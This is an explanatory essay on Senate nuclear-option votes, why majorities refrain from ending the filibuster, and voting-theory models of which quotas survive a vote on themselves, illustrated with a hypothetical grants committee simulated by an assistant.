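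Both sides have their facts right. The Senate had not voted on these questions before, and since the parliamentarian only advises, there was no ruling to overturn. But if her advice had been the opposite, Thune would not have needed either vote. Padilla's charge about the text is stronger against the first vote, which is hard to reconcile with the words "all points of order", though Reynolds considers the confusion between the subsections "at least plausibly real". The charge is weaker against the second vote because, as the Eno Center for Transportation points out, the Act does not say who decides what counts as a rule.

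The disagreement affects even simple counts, so anyone estimating how often majorities do this has to decide first what to count. Schumer called the September vote the third use of the nuclear option that year. Fox News' *Senate Republicans confirm nearly 50 of Trump's picks for energy, land management* (2026) called it the fourth use ever. If that total includes 2013, 2017 and 2019, it excludes May.

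Earlier in the same day's debate, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, an opponent, correctly predicted the new point of order, its purpose and the outcome. But he expected the parliamentarian to advise that it was out of order and the majority to overrule her. Instead, Capito submitted the question. A similar mistake in a simulation could be more serious, because Collins cared about which procedure was used, and a few more senators like her could have defeated a direct reversal.

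### The case for a majority's right to change the rules

Some defenders of the nuclear option go beyond reinterpreting the rules and argue that a majority of the Senate has always had the right to change them, regardless of what the rules require. The best-known version of this argument is Gold and Gupta's *The Constitutional Option to Change Senate Rules and Procedures* (2004). Gold was not a neutral observer, since he had recently advised the Republican majority leader, but the argument had supporters in both parties long before the paper appeared.

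The argument starts from the Constitution, which lets each chamber determine the rules of its proceedings and does not require a supermajority. The first Senate adopted its rules by majority vote in 1789. On this view, a majority today has the same power, and no earlier Senate can take it away. A rule that lets a minority block any vote on changing the rules takes that power away in practice, so it cannot bind a new Senate.

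Gold and Gupta quote an analogy that Senator Robert Byrd drew in 1979. Byrd was sure that if one Congress passed a law requiring a two-thirds vote for all future laws, the next Congress would ignore that requirement and repeal the law by majority vote. Senator Thomas Walsh had made a similar argument in 1917. He added that without its old rules, the Senate would fall back on general parliamentary procedure, which has its own ways of ending debate.

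The constitutional option has mostly worked as a threat. Gold and Gupta argue that in 1917, 1959, 1975 and 1979, the minority agreed to change the rules once it saw that a majority might go ahead without it. This is good evidence that senators took the threat seriously, but weaker evidence that they accepted the argument behind it. According to testimony from the Brennan Center, the Senate adopted its first cloture rule in 1917 by 76 votes to 3 and never formally considered Walsh's argument.

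Gold and Gupta thought a majority could also use its power by setting a precedent. In their plan, a senator would wait until debate had run for a long time, then raise a point of order that further debate would only cause delay. The chair would agree, and the majority would table any appeal. From 2013 onwards, majorities instead reversed rulings that the chair had made against them. This method works with a chair who follows the parliamentarian's advice, but senators must vote openly against a ruling the parliamentarian supports.

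Opponents reply that the Senate is a continuing body, because only a third of its seats come up at each election, and that its rules therefore carry over from one Congress to the next. Rule V has expressly provided for this since 1959. The Constitution does not specify how many votes a rules change requires, and the Senate has used its power to decide. A majority can amend the rules, but only after two-thirds vote to end debate. Reformers call this a catch-22, because the rule they want to change prevents them from changing it.

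In 1957, Vice President Richard Nixon took a middle position. In his opinion, the old rules carried over into a new Congress, except for any that denied the majority its right to make rules. He added that this was only an opinion, since the Senate itself has to decide constitutional questions.

The argument about earlier Senates applies only at the start of a Congress, and none of the changes from 2013 to 2025 happened then. This is a weakness even if the Senate is not a continuing body. By September 2025 the senators had worked under their rules for eight months, so they could not easily claim that an earlier Senate had imposed those rules on them against their will. Defending these changes requires a broader argument. In *Filibuster reform made simple*, the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar accepts that the Senate's rules carry forward by inertia, but holds that a simple majority can change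 them on any day because majority rule is a basic principle of the Constitution. If he is right, the Senate's status as a continuing body no longer matters. But if the Constitution lets each chamber choose its own threshold, his argument fails even on opening day.

Courts generally refuse to examine how a chamber passed a bill, as the Eno Center for Transportation notes, so senators will probably have to settle for themselves whether a majority can set aside a rule. The procedure they use can determine the answer. In 1963 Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked the Senate whether a majority could end debate on a rule change at the start of a session. Senators could debate that question without limit, so submitting it helped the opponents of reform. In September 2025 the chair also submitted a question, but the majority wanted the answer to be no, so it could win at once by tabling the question.

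Another objection is that these votes contradict the rule's plain text. A right to change the rules by majority vote would justify amending Rule XXII to say "a majority", but not reading "three-fifths" to mean a majority, as the chair in effect has to do after a reversal. Gold and Gupta avoid this difficulty by treating a precedent as another way of making rules. In their view, senators who reverse the chair are making a new rule, even though they are asked whether the chair applied the old one correctly. This is a fairly good description of what the Senate does, but it fits another body only if that body lets precedents override its written rules.

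### Version B of the grants example

In version B, the grants committee's rule requires six votes for "advocacy, including litigation". The grant has five supporters who, like Thune's 53 Republicans, are too few to amend the rule but enough to overturn the chair's ruling.

The majority would need fewer steps than the Senate did. Under *Robert's Rules*, each member can speak only once on an appeal, so the four opponents cannot prolong debate indefinitely to prevent a vote, and nobody has to arrange a reconsideration first.

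But the same manual lets the chair refuse an appeal when the rule is clear, so the Senate's record is a poor guide to such a committee unless the chair is weak or the members have overridden clear rules before.

The supporters would also have little support for their reading, because the text names litigation. In September the Senate majority could point to the 2013 precedent, and in May it could point to two subsections that seemed to conflict. The constitutional option does not help the supporters much either. If the same nine people adopted the six-vote rule, no earlier committee is binding them, and nothing in version B gives a majority a higher right to make the rules. The parent foundation's bylaws might give it that right, which is the case in version C.

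The supporters have no votes to spare, so the outcome depends on the member least willing to vote against the rule's wording. Suppose each supporter has a 60 per cent chance of voting against it, compared with the 90 per cent assumed for the ambiguous rule in version A. If they decide independently, the chance that all five will do so is about 8 per cent (0.6⁵). If they all decide the same way, it is 60 per cent. The corresponding figures in version A were 59 and 90 per cent, so a mistake about whether members will act together matters more when the rule is clear.

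The outcome could also depend on whether the chair rules on the question or submits it to the members. A supporter who thinks like Collins might refuse to reverse a correct ruling but be willing to answer the question if the chair hasn't ruled. If she is the fifth vote, a chair who wants the grant to pass could get it through by declining to rule.

No Republican senator voted against the party on the appeal of 11 September, which suggests that members will act together, but those senators shared a party and their leader had planned the vote. An assistant has less reason to expect five members of a nine-member committee without parties to vote together against a written rule they can all read. The committee's own minutes are better evidence of whether they would.

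## When does a majority that could change the rules hold back?

The five supporters in version B have enough votes to overturn the chair's ruling, and a simulation with played-out rules has to predict whether they would do so. US Senate majorities face the same choice over the filibuster, which blocks a bill by preventing debate on it from ending. Majorities have used the nuclear option for nominations, but by December 2026 none had used it to end the filibuster for ordinary legislation. In a summary of the research, the Center for Effective Government concludes that Senate majorities have the power to change the practice and have mostly chosen not to.

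### Reasons for restraint

A majority may hold back because its members expect to be in the minority later. Thune gave this reason on Fox News in November 2026, after Republicans had lost the midterm elections. He said that the filibuster gives a minority a voice and that "We are going to be that minority" (quoted in AMAC's *Six Weeks Left*, 2026).

This reasoning works only if restraint now makes the other side more likely to hold back later. Suppose a senator puts a value of 10 on what her party could pass this year without the filibuster, and expects to lose 30 if the other party ever governs without it. She thinks the other party has an 80 per cent chance of taking over, and a 50 per cent chance of keeping the filibuster if her own party keeps it. Holding back then saves her 0.8 × 0.5 × 30 = 12 on average, which is more than 10, so she keeps the filibuster. If she puts the second chance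 at only 25 per cent, holding back saves her 6, and she should vote to end the filibuster now.

Senator Mike Lee made that argument to his fellow Republicans on 1 December 2026, writing that they should end the filibuster first if Democrats were going to end it in January. Thune had heard the argument and answered that "we're not going to hand them the keys", according to Twitchy's *John Thune Pleads With Democrats Not to Nuke the Filibuster* (2026). He also thought that if Republicans ended the filibuster first, they would share the blame for whatever Democrats passed, a drawback that the arithmetic above leaves out.

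Some members value the rule for itself or for what it does for them. The political scientists Schickler and Wawro argue that the filibuster survives mainly because senators benefit from it as individuals. A senator who can hold up business can extract concessions from a president and draw attention to a favourite cause. Schickler, in *What the Filibuster Tells Us About the Senate*, adds that rules can give legislators political cover. Roll Call's *Senate Institutionalists Here's Why to Vote No on the Nuclear Option* (2005) appealed to the same interest, warning that a majority that defined the rules for itself would erode each senator's power.

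The minority may also retaliate by slowing other business. *Limited Obstruction* (2017) models a leader who has time for only some of the available bills and an opponent who can delay a bill but not kill it. Even this modest power gives the opponent considerable influence over which bills the leader takes up. The threat of retaliation is weaker when the minority is already obstructing everything it can.

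Finally, a majority may hold back because it would gain little from the change. A majority that disagrees about its own bills will not pass them under any threshold, and the Center for Effective Government names internal disagreement as the most common reason that majorities fail to enact their agendas. A president may veto what the majority passes. The majority may also be able to pass a bill without changing the rules, since Congress has exempted certain kinds of bill from the filibuster. Brookings' *Exceptions to the Rule* (2016), the opening of a book on these exemptions, notes that majorities have used the exemption for budget bills to make significant policy changes since the 1980s.

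### Do majorities consent to the rules they inherit?

Political scientists disagree about how much of this restraint is voluntary. Keith Krehbiel argued in the 1990s that a legislature's majority chooses its procedures as well as its policies, so a procedure lasts only if a majority accepts it. Schickler and Wawro similarly argue that a committed Senate majority could always have imposed majority cloture, and that the filibuster's survival suggests most senators wanted to keep it.

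Schickler and Wawro rely on two pieces of evidence. The first is from 1890 and 1891, when southern senators filibustered a bill to protect Black Americans' right to vote, and its supporters tried to impose majority cloture. Schickler and Wawro argue that the attempt failed because the bill itself lacked a clear, committed majority, while other scholars think obstruction defeated a majority. The second is the Byrd rule. Senators had discovered that they could pass many kinds of policies by simple majority through reconciliation, the special procedure for budget bills. They could have let this loophole grow without breaking any rule, but they voted unanimously to restrict it.

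Sarah Binder, Anthony Madonna and Steven Smith put more weight on inherited obstacles. In Good Authority (2013), Binder summarised their view that the nuclear option has generally been technically feasible but not always politically feasible. The Senate long ago dropped the motion that other assemblies use to end debate by majority vote, so a later majority that wants to end debate this way has to break openly with established procedure. Some senators who dislike the filibuster may be unwilling to do that.

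Binder and Smith also identified 16 bills that filibusters killed between 1917 and 1975 even though a majority in each chamber and the president appeared to support them. Wawro (2010), in *The Filibuster and Filibuster Reform in the U.S. Senate, 1917–1975*, calls their evidence on the filibuster's effects compelling, but adds that nobody can be certain whether the civil rights bills before the 1960s had committed majorities. A senator can also support a bill and still prefer to keep the rule that blocks it.

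An episode from 1975 fits both accounts. On 20 February the Senate voted 51–42 to kill a point of order against ending debate on a rules change by majority vote, which arguably set a precedent for majority cloture. Senator James Allen then had the reformers' motion divided and filibustered each part. Six days later the Senate undid the precedent, 53–43, as part of a compromise that lowered the cloture threshold from two-thirds to three-fifths for most business. Obstruction had made the victory hard to use, as Binder, Madonna and Smith would expect. But Wawro reports that the reformers also disagreed about whether they wanted majority cloture at all.

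Both camps agree that a majority has the power to change the rules. They disagree about whether a majority that leaves the rules alone dislikes the change or finds it too difficult. The best evidence comes from occasions when the change was easy to make. The Byrd rule is a strong example for Schickler and Wawro, though it dates from the 1980s, when the parties were less polarised.

In the week of the 2013 change, Binder wrote that Democrats had made it much easier for any cohesive and frustrated majority to change the rules this way again. She was right about nominations, for which majorities changed the rules again in 2017, 2019 and 2025. But the filibuster on legislation survived under majorities of both parties, which favours Schickler and Wawro's account, although neither majority was cohesive on whether to end it.

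An assistant needs different evidence depending on why the majority holds back. If members accept a rule because they like it, their stated views are a good guide to what they will do. If they accept it because they fear the consequences of breaking it, one successful override may change their behaviour even though their opinions stay the same.

### Restraint in 2005, 2022 and 2026

In the spring of 2005, Democrats were filibustering several of President George W. Bush's judicial nominees. The Republican majority leader promised to end such filibusters through a ruling by the presiding officer. Democrats promised to respond by obstructing nearly all other Senate business, and a small group of senators then negotiated a deal that prevented both the ruling and the obstruction, as Brookings' *The Senate Syndrome* recounts. The group had seven members from each party. Republicans held 55 seats,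 so without the seven Republicans in the group, their leader had only 48 votes.

The deal is weak evidence for any single explanation. The seven Republicans may have feared retaliation, valued the rule, or expected to need it later, and the Senate never voted on the question. The threat of retaliation mattered less eight years later. Binder quotes Harry Reid, then the Democratic majority leader, asking what more Republicans could do to slow down the country.

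Reid's majority also cared how far the change would go. In July 2013 Reid threatened to end filibusters only for executive nominees. Washington Monthly's *The Nuclear Senate Defused* (2013) concludes that he seems to have won over wavering Democrats by leaving judges out. By November enough of them had accepted a change that also covered most judicial nominees.

The January 2022 vote clearly shows that senators can support a bill without being willing to override a rule to pass it. Democrats held 50 of the 100 seats, and Vice President Kamala Harris could break ties. Their voting rights bill had passed the House. Senators Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema said they supported it but would not change the Senate's rules, according to PBS's *Voting rights bill blocked by Republican filibuster*. Schumer proposed changing the rules for this bill only, to require a "talking filibuster". Opponents would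 have had to keep speaking on the floor, and once they finished, a simple majority could have passed the bill.

Cloture on the voting rights bill failed 49–51. Axios' *Democrats fail to change Senate rules to pass voting rights bill* (2022) notes that Schumer supported the bill but switched his vote to "no" for procedural reasons, so the bill had 50 supporters. Later that evening the Senate voted 52–48 to uphold the chair's ruling against the proposed rules change. The Senate Press Gallery's *Wednesday, January 19, 2022* (2022) records that Manchin and Sinema joined all the Republicans. A simulation that assumed every supporter of the bill would also vote against the ruling would have predicted a 50–50 tie, which would have overturned it.

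Changing the rule could have achieved something, since the president supported the bill. All 50 Democrats risked retaliation and being in the minority later, yet 48 were willing to go ahead. Manchin and Sinema probably differed from the rest in how much they valued the rule or the political cover it gave them. Personal leverage is a less convincing explanation, because if a simple majority had been enough, Democrats would have needed all 50 of their votes to pass a bill that every Republican opposed, and either senator could have blocked it.

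In 2026 President Donald Trump demanded that Republicans end the filibuster so that they could pass the SAVE America Act, which would tighten the rules on voting. Thune agreed that people should have to prove their citizenship when they register to vote. But in February, as Thomas (2026) reports, he said the votes to end the filibuster were "not even close". He also warned that a talking filibuster could tie up the Senate for a long time. In July, according to Raw Story's *John Thune drops hammer on Trump's push to rewrite Senate rules* (2026), he said he had met with about 20 Republicans and counted 15 noes.

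With 53 seats, Republicans could lose three votes and still overturn a ruling, because a 50–50 tie is enough in the Senate. Fifteen noes would have left them with at most 38 votes. Thune opposed the change and never tested his count with a vote, and his figure also covered a second proposal, on home-state senators' power to block nominees. Even so, Republicans would have had the votes only if he was wrong about at least 12 of the 15.

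These were largely the same senators who had voted unanimously in September 2025 to overturn the chair's ruling on groups of nominees. They were willing to break a rule that slowed confirmations but not one that protected them from the other party's legislation. The prospect of being in the minority later explains this fairly well. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, so the idea that the change would gain them little doesn't explain it well.

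### The incoming majority of 56

The Democratic caucus will hold 56 seats from 3 January 2027. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) calculates that Democrats will need 51 votes to change the filibuster by precedent, because Vice President JD Vance can break ties for the Republicans. They can therefore lose five of their own. The article lists four who have publicly opposed ending the filibuster outright: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King.

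Two newcomers could raise that number to six. Townhall's *We All Know Dems Want to Nuke This Procedural Hurdle From Orbit* (2026) reproduces posts about both. Roy Cooper wants to keep the filibuster for now because he says it stops bad bills, and Josh Turek opposes full abolition but favours a talking filibuster. If all six keep these positions, abolition has 50 votes, one too few. Cooper's reason will be much weaker once his own party decides which bills reach the floor, and a talking filibuster would gain at least Turek's vote. A limited change therefore looks more likely than abolition.

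Senate Democratic leaders have not committed to changing the filibuster. Schumer won re-election as leader on 1 December and said the caucus would discuss it "at great length" (Shutt and Figueroa, *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*). Chris Van Hollen, his defeated rival, told PBS that he wants the caucus to agree on how much Republican obstruction would justify rewriting the rule (transcribed in RealClearPolitics, *Van Hollen*, 2026). He says the whole caucus has never had this conversation (Truthout, *Van Hollen Says Democrats Must Pursue Filibuster Reform to Raise Minimum Wage*). Wawro cautioned that Democrats will not all vote the same way (quoted in Greene, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, 2026).

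Democrats also have less to gain than Republicans had. Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and they are 11 votes short of the 67 needed to override him. Some Democrats therefore want to wait until they also hold the presidency, but The New Republic's *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster* argues that changing the rule under a Republican president would look less like a power grab.

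### Estimating willingness to override

The number of members who support a motion can differ from the number willing to override a rule to pass it, and the size of the gap varies. Three Senate episodes allow a direct comparison because senators voted on both questions within days or hours. The figures for 2022 and 2025 count the majority leader as a supporter when he voted "no" on cloture only for procedural reasons.

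| Episode | Voted to end debate | Voted for a simple majority or a changed rule to prevail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1969, lowering the cloture threshold | 51 | 45 | 6 |
| January 2022, voting rights | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| September 2025, grouped nominations | 53 | 53 | 0 |

A simulation should therefore give each member two probabilities, one for supporting the motion and one for overriding the rule. The second has to be estimated from that member's earlier procedural votes and statements. A refusal to override is most informative when the member gives something up by refusing, as Manchin and Sinema did when an override would have helped a bill they supported. Praise for a supermajority rule is weaker evidence when it comes from a member whose side is in the minority, because the rule helps that side.

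Statements also go out of date. Fetterman called for ending the filibuster when he ran for the Senate in 2022, then defended it in July 2026. *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* (Cole, 2026) describes how his fellow Pennsylvanian Dave McCormick, a Republican, moved from firmly opposing an end to the filibuster towards being conditionally open to it. Each changed his mind in a way that suited his party at the time. Fetterman's position will become a disadvantage in January, when his party could use the votes.

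In version B, every supporter had a 60 per cent chance of voting against the rule's wording. Suppose instead that the committee's minutes show four of them readily doing so before. The fifth has had three chances to override a clear rule for a result she wanted and has taken one. If the assistant started by treating every rate from zero to one as equally likely for her, its estimate after those three votes is (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40 per cent. If the other four are at 90 per cent each and everyone decides independently, the probability that the grant passes is 0.9⁴ × 0.4, or about 26 per cent. If she had refused all three times, the estimate for her would be 20 per cent and the grant's chance about 13 per cent. The assistant learns more from studying her record than from refining its estimates for the other four.

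### Testing a simulator on past votes

A tester could check such estimates against past procedural votes by giving the simulator only what was known before each vote, such as the rules, the seats, earlier votes and members' statements. The simulator would then estimate how each member would vote and how likely the override was to succeed. Wawro's history describes a series of votes that could serve as tests. Senator Clinton Anderson repeatedly moved at the opening of a new Congress that the Senate consider adopting new rules, hoping to change the cloture rule by majority vote. The Senate tabled his motion 70–21 in 1953, 55–38 in 1957 and 60–36 in 1959. A good simulator should predict all three defeats and the jump in support from 1953 to 1957.

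A simulation should also predict overrides better than simple forecasts do. According to Brookings' *Did the U.S. Senate Just Go Nuclear?*, senators have overruled the presiding officer in roughly a quarter of appeals since the Second World War. One simple forecast would give every appeal a 25 per cent chance of success, and another would assume that members vote on procedure as they do on substance. Forecasts can be compared by their Brier scores, where lower is better. The score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the override succeeds and 0 if it fails.

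| Forecast | January 2022 (failed) | September 2025 (succeeded) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent for every appeal | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Members vote as on substance | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 per cent for every appeal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On these two votes, both forecasts do worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. Two votes are far too few to rank forecasting methods, but they show why a simulator needs information about the particular members and rule.

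Famous episodes are poor tests for language models, which have probably read how they ended. Removing the names may not help if the vote counts and the sequence of motions are recognisable. A vote on the filibuster in 2027 would be a better test, if the tester recorded the prediction beforehand. Roll calls also leave out much of the restraint a simulator has to predict, because leaders often avoid votes they expect to lose. The Senate never voted on the rule change proposed in 2005, and Thune did not hold a vote on ending the filibuster in 2026. A test should include these cases and require the simulator to predict whether a vote would take place.

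Even passing the test would show only that a simulator can model the Senate. There have been few major attempts to change the cloture rule, and each affected the next, so ten episodes provide less evidence than ten separate assemblies would. Senators also belong to parties, vote in public and face elections. In a grants committee without parties, the five who support litigation today may be on different sides of the next dispute, so each has a reason to keep the six-vote rule. The four opponents may have little other business to hold up, but with a deadline near, even a short delay could make an applicant lose its grant.

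An assistant could instead record its forecast before each of the committee's own procedural votes and score it afterwards, but a committee that meets four times a year might take several years to hold ten such votes.

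## Which voting rules survive a vote on themselves?

With played-out rules, the simulated members can vote on their own voting rules, and some rules would not survive the vote. The best-known model of this problem is in Barbera and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2000). They call a voting rule self-stable if a group that used it to decide on its replacement would keep it. Some of the theorists who let members choose from a wider range of rules found that only dictatorship survives.

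### How members choose a quota

In the model, n voters will decide between the status quo and a change. The quota, s, is the number of votes the change needs. The voters don't yet know what the proposal will be, but each voter i has a known probability pᵢ of favouring it, independently of the others. A voter gets a utility of 1 if the group makes the decision she wants, and 0 otherwise.

If she favours the change, she gets her way when at least s − 1 of the others favour it too. If she opposes it, she gets her way when at most s − 1 of the others favour it. Her expected utility from quota s is therefore:

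Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × P(at least s − 1 others favour it) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(at most s − 1 others favour it)

A quota s is self-stable if there is no other quota that s or more voters strictly prefer to it.

Suppose there are three voters, and each has a 0.2 probability of favouring change.

| Quota | Favours change and wins | Opposes change and wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.200 | 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512 | 0.712 |
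| 2 | 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 | 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.800 | 0.808 |

All three voters like a quota of 2 best, so majority rule stays. They prefer it to unanimity even though each of them opposes four changes out of five, because quotas 2 and 3 give different results only when exactly two of the three favour a change, and each voter is then twice as likely to be one of the two as to be the one left over. The same reasoning applies whenever all the voters have the same probability of favouring a change, however low or high. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule is then the only self-stable quota if the number of voters is odd.

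A voter's preferred quota depends on how likely she is to favor change compared with the others. If she is more likely to favor it, she will often be among the supporters when a proposal has only a few, so she wants a lower quota.

The grants committee could be divided this way. Suppose that, before any litigation group applied, five members each had a 0.6 probability of favouring a typical advocacy grant and the other four each had a 0.5 probability. If exactly five of the nine favour a grant, each of the keener five has a 61 per cent chance of being among them, and each of the other four has a 49 per cent chance. The keener five therefore want five votes to be enough, while the other four narrowly prefer six. The existing six-vote threshold is self-stable, because lowering it takes six votes and only five members want to. A five-vote threshold would also be self-stable, because only four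 members would want to raise it, so the committee would keep whichever of the two thresholds it started with.

### Groups with no self-stable quota

A group with only two types of voter always has at least one self-stable quota, though it need not be majority rule. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, four voters each favour change with probability 0.01 and six with probability 0.99. The six prefer a quota of 4 and the four prefer a quota of 8. Majority rule (6 votes out of 10) is not self-stable because the six have enough votes to lower the quota. Only quotas of 7 and 8 are self-stable.

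With three types, there may be no self-stable quota at all. Barbera and Jackson give the example of five voters, three with a probability of 1/2 of favouring change, a fourth with 3/8 and a fifth with 3/16. Their formula gives these expected utilities:

| Quota | Voters 1–3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Vote under this quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.251 | all five would raise it to 2 |
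| 2 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.465 | voters 4 and 5 raise it to 3 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.717 | voters 1–3 lower it to 2 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.684 | 0.824 | voters 1–4 lower it to 3 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.821 | all five would lower it to 4 |

The quota ends up alternating between 2 and 3, because three voters are enough to lower it from 3 and two are enough to raise it from 2.

This instability depends on a gain of only 0.002 in expected utility, which voters 1 to 3 get by lowering the quota from 3 to 2. If the time or goodwill lost by calling a vote on the rules outweighed that gain, they would keep majority rule.

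Barbera and Jackson also show that fewer than half of all possible groups lack a self-stable quota. Each group that lacks one has a mirror image, in which each voter's probability of favouring change becomes her probability of opposing it, and this mirror-image group does have a self-stable quota. If a group rules out quotas below a majority, it always has a self-stable quota. Quotas below a majority also allow half the members to pass a change and the other half to then reverse it.

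### A separate rule for changing the rule

Many organisations make it harder to change their voting rules than to pass an ordinary decision. Barbera and Jackson represent this with a pair of quotas, (s, S), which they call a constitution. Ordinary decisions need s votes, and changing s needs S votes. The constitution is self-stable if there is no other ordinary quota that S or more voters strictly prefer to s.

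In the five-voter example, majority rule survives if changing the quota takes four votes, since only three voters want to lower the quota. Every group has at least one self-stable constitution, because majority rule always survives if changing it takes a unanimous vote. Voters would unanimously lower the quota only if each of them did better on average under a lower one, which is impossible because majority rule gives the highest total utility. The quota that the median voter prefers also survives, as long as changing it takes at least a majority.

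The familiar combination of majority rule for ordinary decisions and a two-thirds vote for amendments is less secure. In Barbera and Jackson's example, five of the 16 voters almost never favour change and the other eleven almost always do. Majority rule requires nine votes for change, but the eleven would prefer a lower quota, and they can adopt one because they make up more than two-thirds of the group. Roughly, a two-thirds amendment rule protects majority rule when between one-third and two-thirds of the voters are more inclined to change than a weighted average of the others.

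An assistant could estimate the probabilities from members' past votes. Barbera and Jackson suggest a similar test for the US Senate, where senators who more often support change should oppose proposals to raise the threshold for ending debate. A small committee may not have enough votes on record for this. A few years of minutes are not enough to distinguish a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.52, and that difference changes the result in the grants example. The four less keen members prefer a six-vote threshold if their probability is 0.50. If it is 0.52, they prefer five, as the other members already do, and the six-vote threshold is no longer self-stable.

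### When members know how they will vote

So far, the voters have chosen a rule before knowing the proposal, but an assistant often starts its simulation later, when most members already have a view on the question. Barbera and Jackson show that, in that case, a vote on the quota s, taken under s itself, does not change the outcome.

If the quota s is more than half the members, the side that would gain from a new quota lacks the votes to adopt it. When at least s members favour the change, it passes, and its opponents are too few to raise the quota first. Otherwise it fails, and its supporters are too few to lower the quota. In version B, for example, the five supporters can neither approve the grant nor amend the six-vote threshold.

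The argument does not work for quotas of half or less. If two of five members can pass a change, and two favour it, the three opponents have enough votes to raise the quota to three and block the change.

Jeong and Kim (2024), in *On the (robust) ex post stability of constitutions*, give a general condition for a voting rule to survive when the group uses it to vote on itself. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, summarises the condition as requiring that the members cannot be divided into two camps that could each pass a proposal against the other. Any quota above half meets this condition. Jeong and Kim (2023), in *Stable constitutions*, found that the same constitutions are stable whether members know everyone's preferences or only their own, so an assistant working with this model would not have to estimate how much the members know about each other's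 positions.

### When the rule is easier to change than to satisfy

The result differs if S is smaller than s, so that changing the quota takes fewer votes than meeting it. Suppose S and s are both more than half the members, and k members favour the change and will vote on the rules accordingly.

- If k is at least s, the change passes under the existing quota. Its opponents cannot raise the quota first, because they are fewer than half the members.
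- If k is at least S but less than s, the supporters lower the quota to k and then pass the change.
- If k is less than S, the supporters can neither pass the change nor lower the quota.

If S is smaller than s, the change passes whenever k is at least S. Otherwise, the supporters gain nothing from a rule change, and the quota that applies is s. The effective quota is therefore the smaller of s and S.

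In version B, if the members can use an appeal to set aside the six-vote threshold, S and the effective quota are both five in practice. If the chair can refuse the appeal, S is six again. An assistant should therefore look for the easiest way to change or override a rule, which may not be the amendment procedure.

Barbera and Jackson describe the US Senate as having an ordinary quota (s) of about 60 per cent and an amendment quota (S) of 67 per cent, which makes the effective quota 60 per cent. In practice, though, the nuclear option lowers S to a bare majority, and this becomes the effective quota for any business on which enough senators are willing to use that option. When k is below s, the count should therefore include only the supporters who are willing to change the rule.

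Until 2000, school bonds in California needed the approval of two-thirds of those voting, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. Barbera and Jackson call this arrangement "inherently unstable". That year, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which was too little to approve a bond under either the old threshold or the new one.

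Proposition 39 needed only a simple majority to pass, but its supporters did not lower the threshold for school bonds to a simple majority. The whole state voted on the proposition, while each school district votes on its own bonds, so 60 per cent of the voters in one district could not have lowered the threshold for themselves. The derivation applies more directly to a committee, because the same members vote on the rule and the grant, perhaps within the same hour.

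### Choosing among all possible rules

Barbera and Jackson let voters replace a quota only with another quota, so everyone's vote always counts equally. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, considered a much wider range of rules for choosing among any number of options. In his model, voters rank voting rules by the options those rules would select. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself when the group uses it to choose between itself and rival rules.

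Suppose the nine committee members have to choose one of three applicants. Four members rank them A-B-C, three rank them B-C-A and two rank them C-B-A. Under plurality voting, where the applicant with the most first choices wins, A gets the grant. A rival rule might select the applicant who beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. That is B, who beats A five votes to four and C seven to two. If the committee now uses plurality voting to decide between the two rules, the five members who prefer B to A will choose the rival, and plurality voting will be replaced.

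Koray proved that this problem is widespread among rules that treat all options alike and choose any option that everyone ranks first. If such a rule always selects itself, whatever the voters' preferences and the rival rules, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences decide everything. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, 2025) showed the same for rules that face only one rival at a time. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) extended Koray's approach to rules that use chance.

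Hermida-Rivera and Kerman found an exception for cases where one option beats every other option head to head. The grants example suggests why. The rule that selected B would also win a vote on itself, because no other applicant has a majority over B. But when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a majority prefers another applicant to whichever one a rule selects, and that majority would vote for a rule that selects the applicant they prefer.

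Barbera and Jackson avoid Koray's conclusion by requiring less of a voting rule. In their model, a rule stays in place unless enough voters agree to replace it, so it does not have to win against its rivals. Their voters also choose between only two options at a time and do not yet know what those options will be. Most committees are closer to Barbera and Jackson's model on the first point, since a motion to change the rules fails unless it gets the required votes.

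### When only dictatorship maintains itself

Gafni combines the two approaches. As in Barbera and Jackson's model, members vote on future proposals they cannot yet identify, and the existing rule stays unless a vote under that rule replaces it. But members can also adopt rules that give some people more power than others. He calls a rule self-maintaining if no vote under that rule would replace it.

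Suppose each of the nine committee members is equally likely to favour or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each member gets her way about 64 per cent of the time. Five members could use their majority to restrict voting to themselves, and each would then get her way 69 per cent of the time. Three of those five could then do the same and reach 75 per cent.

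The last steps to dictatorship require votes from members who have nothing to gain. Two of the three could adopt a rule under which either of them can pass a proposal alone. Each would still get her way 75 per cent of the time, so both would be indifferent to the change. If they voted for it anyway, either of them could then pass a motion making herself dictator.

Gafni proves that, under the following conditions, only dictatorship is self-maintaining:

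- Each member is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others.
- Members may adopt any rule that follows a unanimous vote and never rejects a proposal because it gained support.
- Indifferent members may vote for a new rule.
- Members do not consider what further changes the new rule might lead to.

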